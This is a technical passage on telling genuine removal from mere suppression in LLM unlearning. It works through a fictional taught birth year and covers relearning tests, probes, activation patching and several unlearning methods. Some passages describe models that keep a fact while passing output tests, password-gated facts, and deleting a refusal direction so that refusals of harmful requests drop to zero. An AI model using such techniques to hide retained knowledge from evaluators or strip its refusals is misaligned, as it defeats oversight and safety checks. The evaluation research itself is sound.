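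The more favourable results are the ones relevant to a claim taught in a few question-answer pairs. They may not apply to a claim taught with tens of thousands of synthetic documents, because none of these studies tested facts taught that way.

### Testing a single claim with twin models

The retraining test needs hundreds of suppressed facts, and Ilse's developer has only one. Retraining the model on 1931 shows little, because a model that had lost the date would also learn it again. Researchers have tried measuring how quickly a model relearns instead. Deeb and Roger object that this measurement has no reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether relearning in four steps is fast or slow.

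The information definition suggests a way to get a baseline. If the final weights carry no information about the taught year, a model taught 1931 and a model taught 1937 should be impossible to tell apart after suppression. The developer can build both kinds and try:

1. Start from the pre-teaching checkpoint. Teach some copies the original data and others the same data with 1937 in place of 1931. Change everything that follows from the date as well, so that Ilse turns eighteen in 1955 instead of 1949.
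2. Suppress the taught year in every copy with the same loss, settings and stopping rule. The rejected answer is 1931 in one group and 1937 in the other. Choose the preferred answers by the same rule in both.
3. Keep facts that depend on the date, such as the age gap between Ilse and Anton, out of all the training data. Otherwise the groups will differ for a reason that has nothing to do with suppression.
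4. For each model, compute $s = \log p(1931) - \log p(1937)$ after "Ilse Marrow was born in".
5. Subtract the average $s$ of the models taught 1937 from that of the models taught 1931. Call the difference the twin gap.

If the model has no information about the taught year, the twin gap is zero on average. A general preference for one of the years affects both groups equally, so it cancels out.

The developer should then retrain all the models in the same way and measure the gap again. A natural choice of retraining data is other people's birth years in the original wording, since training on similarly worded questions has brought back suppressed names in earlier experiments. **The figures in this table are illustrative**, and show one model from each group:

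| Stage | Taught 1931: probability of 1931 / 1937 | Taught 1937: probability of 1931 / 1937 | Twin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After teaching | 0.95 / 0.002 | 0.002 / 0.95 | 12.3 |
| After suppression | 0.010 / 0.011 | 0.011 / 0.010 | −0.2 |
| After retraining on other people's birth years | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 4.4 |
| If suppression had gone too far | 0.0001 / 0.012 | 0.012 / 0.0001 | −9.6 |

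After suppression, the two models look the same, and neither favours the year it was taught. After retraining, the first model gives 1931 ten times the probability of 1937, and the second gives 1937 eight times the probability of 1931. The retraining data contained nothing about Ilse, so the difference must come from information that survived suppression. In the last row, each model avoids the year it was taught, and this large negative gap reveals the date as clearly as a large positive one would.

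The twins also provide the missing baseline for relearning speed. The developer trains a model from each group on "Ilse Marrow was born in 1931" and counts the steps until the date reaches a probability of 0.5. If the model taught 1931 needs 4 steps and the model taught 1937 needs 11 (also illustrative numbers), the first still had a head start. Repeating the test with 1937 should reverse the order. If it doesn't, one model may learn faster than the other in general.

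A single pair of twins isn't enough, because two training runs on identical data also produce different models. Yang and Yeung measured this by rebuilding their reference models three times. The 90th percentile of the difference in loss on the same fact between rebuilds ranged from 0.82 to 2.92, depending on the model family. By that standard, a gap of −0.2 is negligible, a gap of 2 could easily be chance, and a gap of 4.4 is probably real. The developer should measure the noise for its own model by repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds.

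The number of repeats also limits how strong the evidence can be. With $n$ models in each group, the clearest possible result is that every model in one group scores higher than every model in the other. If the taught year made no difference, the probability of such a complete separation, in either direction, would be

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

The smallest p-value the test can give is 10% with three models in each group, 2.9% with four and 0.8% with five, so meeting the usual 5% standard takes at least four per group. Yang and Yeung's own test was too small when it compared four forgotten facts with four that the model had never learned. After correction for the number of models tested, it could not have rejected any of the 820 suppressed models, however much knowledge they retained. With sixteen never-learned facts, it rejected 498.

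Running eight rounds of teaching and suppression is practical when the teaching data is a few thousand question-answer pairs, but takes much more compute with a large synthetic corpus. The developer's existing model can serve as one of the models taught 1931 if its training data and settings are still available. The other seven models test the procedure rather than that particular model, so the result applies to the developer's model only if its training followed the same steps.

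A model that has lost the exact date but still places Ilse's birth in the 1930s could pass a test that uses only 1931 and 1937, since both years fit. The developer needs further groups taught a year such as 1962 to find out whether the model still knows the decade.

### What a failed recovery leaves open

Successful recovery is strong evidence that the information remained, provided that an untaught model doesn't improve in the same way. An untaught model can also improve when the data isn't random. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on retained data alone can give a model knowledge about the forget set if the two overlap. The untaught model's 31.2% rules this out for the birthdays, and the twins rule it out for Ilse.

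Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence than recovering it, because the retraining may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge from the treated model as they could by fine-tuning the original one. A tester who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

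The format of the retraining data also affects recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that relearning tends to need fewer examples when they resemble the text used for suppression. Deeb and Roger compared several formats and recovered the most when they computed the loss on the whole multiple-choice question as well as the letter and the answer.

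The test could miss facts hidden in certain ways. If suppression blocked each fact in a different part of the model, removing the block on 628 of them might leave the other 157 blocked. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this possibility. Someone could also train a model to give the date only after a password, and retraining without the password might never reveal the date.

A model that still holds the fact can more easily pass tests that only read its outputs, without retraining it. Yang and Yeung showed this by taking models that had been taught the facts and subtracting 10 from the raw scores of the tokens in the answers to be forgotten. This left the knowledge fully intact, but in 12 of 45 cases the altered model passed all their output tests, because its loss on those facts happened to be close to the reference model's. They note that a model suppressed like this relearns the facts immediately.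 Such a model could also pass a test based on the twin gap if the developer measured the gap only before retraining.

Under the information definition, any accuracy above chance sets a minimum on how much information remains. Chance-level accuracy doesn't limit how much could remain, because a better method might still recover some. A developer who reports failing to recover Ilse's birth year should therefore also report the learning rates, data formats and number of training runs they used.

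## What suppression changes inside the model, and methods that aim at removal

If retraining brings back Ilse Marrow's birth year, 1931, the date was still in the weights. But the result doesn't show where it was stored or what kept the model from giving it. Researchers try to find out by comparing the internals of the suppressed and taught models.

### Probes, patching and restored weights

A developer could look for Ilse's birth year by training a probe (a small classifier) to predict the decade of birth from the activations for questions about other invented people, then applying it to the question about Ilse. One correct prediction could be luck, so the twin models described earlier make a better test. If the probe can tell suppressed models taught 1931 from suppressed models taught 1962, some information about the date has survived, though the models may not use it when they answer.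 If the probe finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the date is gone, because the probe reads only activations and the date could remain in weights that the question no longer triggers.

In activation patching, the developer runs the taught and suppressed models on the same question, copies activations at a chosen layer from the taught model into the suppressed one, and lets the suppressed model finish answering. If it answers 1931, its later layers can still turn those activations into the answer. However, the activations may already contain the date, because they come from a model that was taught it. Copying them into the pre-teaching checkpoint, which was never taught the date, might therefore produce 1931 too. The developer can check for this by patching both models and comparing their answers.

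Weight restoration, which resets selected weights to their values in the taught model, needs the same control. If the answer returns, the changes to those weights were necessary for the suppression, but restoring them may also have reintroduced the fact. If the answer does not return, the changes to the other weights are enough to keep the model from answering.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies a form of patching to image classifiers treated with 12 unlearning methods. It restores features of the forgotten class from the original model and interprets the return of correct predictions as suppression. That interpretation is too strong without a comparison to a model that never learned the class.

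### Changed retrieval and stored knowledge

The claim that fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge, but leaves the stored knowledge in place, goes back to Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which researchers often treat as a store of facts. The MLP's output is

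$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed "value vector" in the weights and each coefficient $m_i$ depends on the text being processed. If a value vector favours the token 1931, a model can stop using it by lowering its coefficient, without changing the vector.

Hong and colleagues used DPO and gradient difference to suppress ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, in each of two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then restored one component at a time, in windows of five layers, and measured recovery as

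$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{suppressed}}},$$

where $E$ is the mean squared difference from the original model's token scores. A value of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the value vectors left the score below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs in the middle or late layers raised it above 0.3. Restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it above 0.9. The suppression evidently worked through the coefficients and attention, mainly in late layers.

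These results don't show that the facts were still intact. The restored coefficients came from the original model's processing of the question, so they could have carried the answer themselves, and there was no comparison with a model that had never been taught the facts. An unchanged value vector is also weak evidence that any one fact survived. The model may use the same vector, one that favours 1931, for every fact with that answer, including the opening of the Empire State Building. The link between Ilse and 1931 lies in the weights that set the coefficients, so suppression could erase that link without changing the vector.

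Retraining tests independently support the conclusion that much pretrained knowledge, like the concepts in this study, survives. Deeb and Roger's retraining results suggest the opposite for taught birthdays, and Hong and colleagues did not test taught facts.

### Neurons that block the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for individual neurons that suppress an answer. They estimated the influence of a neuron with activation $h$ on an answer with probability $P$ as

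$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against the answer. Positive influence should shrink if training erased the fact, whereas negative influence should grow if training only hid it.

The researchers suppressed facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B and found that negative influence usually grew much more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". After suppression with gradient difference, these neurons were mostly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a token draws on, so they may cut the connection between a person's name and the facts about that person.

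A flaw in the influence score could produce some of this pattern. In a choice between two answers, the gradient of $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$. If suppression lowers $P$ from 0.95 to 0.33, this factor rises from about 0.05 to 0.22. Positive and negative influences would then both grow more than fourfold even if every neuron behaved as before.

A separate measurement is better evidence for blocking. The researchers applied the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and checked whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, compared with 50% by chance. The model had learned to avoid the correct answer, which requires information about what that answer is.

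Yang and colleagues' remedy, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty on changes in negative influence, so training has to reduce positive influence instead. They tested it by retraining suppressed models on 10% of the forgotten questions and scoring them on the rest. In a milder test, they retrained the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table gives the highest scores reached with Llama. The celebrity scores are accuracy on three-option questions, and the TOFU scores measure overlap with the wording of the correct answers.

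| Method | Celebrities, forgotten questions | Celebrities, unrelated instructions | TOFU, before retraining | TOFU, forgotten questions | TOFU, unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 19.5% | 48.7% | 23.4% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 19.3% | 45.4% | 21.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 19.6% | 87.4% | 26.6% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | model collapsed | model collapsed | model collapsed |
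| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 88.0% | 20.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 17.8% | 31.8% | 21.1% |

Every method started at 0% on the celebrity questions because the researchers kept only those that the suppressed model answered wrongly. A model that guessed afresh would score about 33%, and only the results for gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU are clearly above that.

The TOFU results matter more for Ilse, because the researchers had taught those facts by fine-tuning. The taught model scored 90.4%, so DPO and RMU left almost everything recoverable. SSIUU did far better, but its rise from 17.8% to 31.8% is hard to interpret. The retraining set had about four questions on the same small group of authors, and an untaught model might also score higher after learning TOFU's stock phrasing, but the researchers did not retrain one. The results show that SSIUU leaves less to recover than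 the other methods, but not that it leaves nothing.

A suppressed model might also keep a fact but refuse to give it. In many chat models, one direction in the activations largely controls refusal, and deleting it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Tests in 2026 covered six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose knowledge of hazardous biology had been suppressed. Only one, made with a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough for a proper test. Deleting that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not restore the suppressed knowledge.

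Deleting a different direction, the average difference between the original and suppressed models' activations on biology questions, raised accuracy in the same version from 34% to 58%, compared with 73% for the original model. The knowledge had therefore survived, and something other than refusal was suppressing it. Judging by the model's written explanations, though, fewer than half of the newly correct answers reflected real understanding. These tests concerned pretrained knowledge, and they don't show what happens in a model trained to say "I don't know", because the one version of that type had no usable refusal direction.

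### Contrastive losses on activations

The contrastive losses described so far compare the probabilities of answers. Other methods compare activations, on the theory that a fact is easier to remove once it is represented separately from the knowledge the model should keep.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose CLReg, an extra term for an existing unlearning loss. It averages a late layer's activations over a text to get one vector. Let $a$ be the vector for a forget question, $p$ that for a paraphrase of it and $n$ that for a retain example. With $s$ as cosine similarity and $\tau$ as a positive constant, one version of the loss is

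$$L_{\text{CLReg}} = -2\tau \log \sigma\left(\frac{s(a,p)-s(a,n)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with similarities in place of log-ratios. It pulls "When was Ilse Marrow born?" towards "In what year was Ilse Marrow born?" and pushes it away from the question about Clara Venn. The paraphrases cover only the question, so this loss doesn't single out 1931 as the answer to forget. The other loss has to lower the probability of that date.

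Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five methods and improved the overall score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. The benchmarks included taught facts (TOFU), books and news taught by fine-tuning, and pretrained knowledge of cybersecurity. With SimNPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the TOFU score rose from 0.774 to 0.813, and a measure of overlap between forget and retain activations fell from 20.2 to 5.9. But forget quality, which tests the model against one that never learned the facts, was 0.002, below the pass mark of 0.05. On the 3-billion-parameter model, one of the five combinations passed.

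Separation seems to help with forgetting. When the researchers first trained with only CLReg and the retain loss, the model could reproduce less of the text it was meant to forget (the score fell from 0.89 to 0.43). Ordinary SimNPO then worked better from that starting point than it did with the same total amount of training but no separation.

Tang and Khanna also retrained the suppressed models on 40 forgotten examples. After plain SimNPO, the model regained 53% of what it had lost within 32 steps. With CLReg, the recovery score (higher means more recovery) fell from 0.383 to 0.130 for gradient difference and by about 0.10 for SimNPO, but rose slightly for NPO, from 0.068 to 0.077. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. A tight, distant cluster of forget examples could also make the suppressed subjects easier to identify.

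FALCON changes what the loss pushes away from. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, first choose the layer where activations for forget and retain texts share the least information. They then take a random vector, reduce its components along the main directions of the model's activations, and use the result as a target, $v$. If $h$ is the current activation for a forget text and $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are activations from a frozen copy of the model, the forget loss is

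$$L_{\text{FALCON}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,v)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,v)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(h,h_j)/\tau}}.$$

FALCON's training moves activations for forget texts towards the artificial target and away from the frozen copy's activations. A second loss keeps activations for retain texts aligned with the frozen copy's. When the two losses conflict, FALCON removes the part of the forget update that opposes the retain update.

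The researchers suppressed hazardous knowledge that the models had learned in pretraining. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy on biology questions fell from 63.7% to 26.7%, close to guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%. In Yi 6B, they found little of the knowledge with the logit lens, and prompts optimised over 2,000 steps to extract it raised biology accuracy only from 27.7% to 28.9%.

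These tests show that the knowledge is hard to reach from the model's inputs, but the main experiments included no retraining. Because FALCON updates only one layer, retraining might recover knowledge stored in the others, as it did in Deeb and Roger's frozen-layer experiment. FALCON's results therefore establish separation but don't show that the knowledge was removed.

### A framework that set out to erase

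The Knowledge Immunization Framework promised more than separation. Its developers now call it the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF) and no longer present it as irreversible deletion. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, describe how it works:

1. Run the model on prompts about one person and prompts about others. The difference between the average activations is that person's "signature".
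2. Insert a small module that splits each activation into a part along the signature and a part perpendicular to it. When the first part is unusually large, the module shrinks it.
3. Collect the model's answers with and without the module. Train a LoRA adapter with DPO to prefer the suppressed answers, along with unlikelihood losses on the original answers and the person's name.

Most of the experiments used real celebrities, so they concerned pretrained knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B named a suppressed person in 1.1% of its answers. Indirect questions, such as those using an alias or a description, recovered information 20% of the time, down from 64% before suppression. Translated questions, and prompts that pressed the model to answer, still succeeded about a third of the time. In one run on taught facts from TOFU, forget quality was 0.99.

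The main evidence for an internal change is EL10, which measures the model's output. It uses the probabilities of the first ten generated tokens to compare how likely words associated with the person are before and after suppression. EL10 is still useful for detecting poor suppression. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely named the suppressed people, yet gave words associated with them 11 times their original probability.

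Activations for prompts about suppressed people also moved 5.9 times as far as those for unrelated prompts, which shows that the change was targeted but not that information was lost. Mahmood and colleagues report no retraining test, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning might recover more. Anyone who can detach the adapter can simply do so to restore all the model's original knowledge of the person.

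### Going back, or subtracting the change

An adapter can also make removal easy, if the developer used it to teach the biographies and never merged it. Detaching the adapter leaves weights that never depended on Ilse's birth year, so they meet the information definition of removal without any test. After full fine-tuning, the developer can get the same guarantee by going back to the checkpoint saved before the teaching. Both methods also discard the neighbouring facts and any later training.

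Some methods reverse an adapter instead of removing it. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023) describes changing the sign of one of the adapter's two matrices, which turns $W + BA$ into $W - BA$. This makes sense for pretrained knowledge, because $W$ itself contains what the developer wants to suppress. For a fact taught by fine-tuning, removing the adapter already restores $W$, which is the goal. Subtracting $BA$ from $W$ would probably make 1931 abnormally unlikely and so leave a trace of the date.

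To keep Anton and Clara, the developer would have to subtract only the part of the weight change that encodes Ilse's date:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{taught}} - \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{date}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{date}}$ is hard to find because facts learned together don't occupy separate, additive parts of the update. Ren and colleagues report that subtraction works in theory when the unwanted task is irrelevant to the retained ones or contradicts them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that subtracting one of two similar tasks can harm the other, and recalling a brother's birth year is very similar to recalling his sister's. Subtraction can also leave knowledge behind. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on harmful text and then negating the change did not remove all its harmful knowledge.

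Newer methods try to isolate the right part of the change. *MAAT* (2026) scores the dimensions of a LoRA adapter by their importance to the forget set, subtracts from the top half and then repairs the damage with further training. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, work layer by layer with the total change $\Delta$ from fine-tuning. They look for a forget component $F$ that minimises

$$\|(\Delta - F)P_f\|^2 + \lambda\|F P_r\|^2 + \gamma\|F\|^2.$$

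Here $P_f$ and $P_r$ pick out the main directions of the layer's inputs on forget and retain texts. The first term makes $F$ account for the change along the forget directions, the second keeps $F$ from affecting the retain directions, and the third limits the size of $F$.

The formula also shows when the method fails. If each set has a single main direction and the cosine similarity between the two is $c$, the solution removes this fraction of the change along the forget direction:

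$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma+\lambda c^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ and $\lambda = 10$, chosen for illustration, the fraction is 91% when $c = 0.1$ but only 11% when $c = 0.9$. Questions about Ilse's and Clara's birth years are worded almost identically, so their directions probably overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues say that their method can't remove sets of examples that lack separable directions. They designed it for whole concepts and tested it mainly on image classes, with a preliminary study on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The calculation takes little compute and needs no gradients from the data, but the method doesn't look suited to removing one date among many.

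### Restoring the earlier answer

When a taught claim replaced something the model already knew, a developer may want the earlier answer back. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether that answer can be recovered after teaching Llama 3 8B false facts about 50 famous people. They trained a LoRA adapter on 3,000 generated passages, which mentioned each false fact about 60 times. Versions of the passages that also contained true facts about unrelated subjects damaged the model's knowledge more.

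Before teaching, the model answered 65.8% of questions about these people correctly. In the most damaging version, this fell to 44.5%. The researchers then applied three methods to the same kind of adapter, with ordinary web text as the retain set and no access to the correct answers. NPO brought accuracy back to 63.9%. A method that maximises the KL divergence from the taught model on the forget texts left it at 44.7%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 38.0%. In a slightly milder version, they tracked the questions that the model had got right before the teaching and wrong after it:

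| Method | Earlier answer restored | New wrong answer | Taught answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent would have scored almost 88% on a test that checked only whether the false answer was gone. It mostly moved probability to other plausible answers, whereas NPO returned it to the original ones. The original knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning that taught the false answer, because the unlearning data didn't contain it.

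Recovery was most likely for relations on which the original model did well, such as citizenship, and least likely for ones such as cause of death. It failed when the researchers caused broader damage by putting five famous names into thousands of unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the methods raised it above 32.4%.

Restoration is a stricter standard than suppression, but it still concerns only the model's output. The false answer might remain in the weights after the true one is restored, just as the true answer had remained while the model gave the false one. Rezaei and colleagues did not retrain the models to find out. Ilse has no earlier birth year to restore, so the equivalent for her is a return to the checkpoint's spread of probability over many years.

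### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the suppressed model is the teacher and the student starts from weights that never depended on Ilse's birth year, the date can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. Information theory makes this precise. With $Y$ as the taught year and $O$ as all the outputs used for training,

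$$I(\text{student};\,Y) \le I(O;\,Y).$$

A date that remains in the teacher's weights can pass to the student only if it affects the outputs the student is trained on. If the teacher gives 1931 an abnormally low probability and the training texts include questions about Ilse, the student may learn to avoid that year too. The developer should exclude such questions, though subtler traces in other outputs are hard to rule out.

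The guarantee holds only if the student doesn't start from the old model's weights. UNDIAL and ERUF also use a form of distillation, but they train the existing model or an adapter attached to it, so the old weights can still hold the fact.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute and may lose some of the teacher's abilities. Starting from the pre-teaching checkpoint takes much less, but a developer who has that checkpoint can usually retrain it on the original biographies without the date instead. Distillation is most useful when those biographies are lost. The argument applies equally to taught and pretrained facts, but it is a theoretical limit and doesn't show how well a student would preserve Anton's and Clara's birth years.

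### Confining the fact while teaching it

The last route has to begin before the model learns the fact. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for knowledge that they may later want to remove. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats training texts in one of three ways:

- Texts labelled as containing the knowledge update only the reserved weights.
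- Texts labelled as free of it pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled texts update everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia from scratch and used selective gradient masking to remove its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything, which took 350 steps. A model trained without articles on biology or related sciences also took 350 steps, and one trained without biology articles alone took 325. A model treated with RMU took only 50. Most relearning tests don't include models trained on filtered data as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, selective gradient masking left hardly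 any head start in relearning biology. It also made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

The method still works when the developer fails to label some texts. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained on fewer than 1 million tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly updated the weights already specialised in Spanish.

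These experiments removed broad areas of knowledge learned from the start of training, rather than a single fact taught by fine-tuning. A developer could adapt the idea to Ilse's biography with two LoRA adapters. Sentences that state or imply the date would update only the first adapter. All other sentences would update only the second, with the first switched off. Deleting the first adapter would then remove the date but keep what the second had learned about Ilse's bookbinding and her brother's birth year.

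If the developer sorted every sentence correctly, the second adapter would be the same as one trained without the date. A separate adapter for the date is therefore useful mainly if the developer wants the model to know the date now but may have to remove it later.
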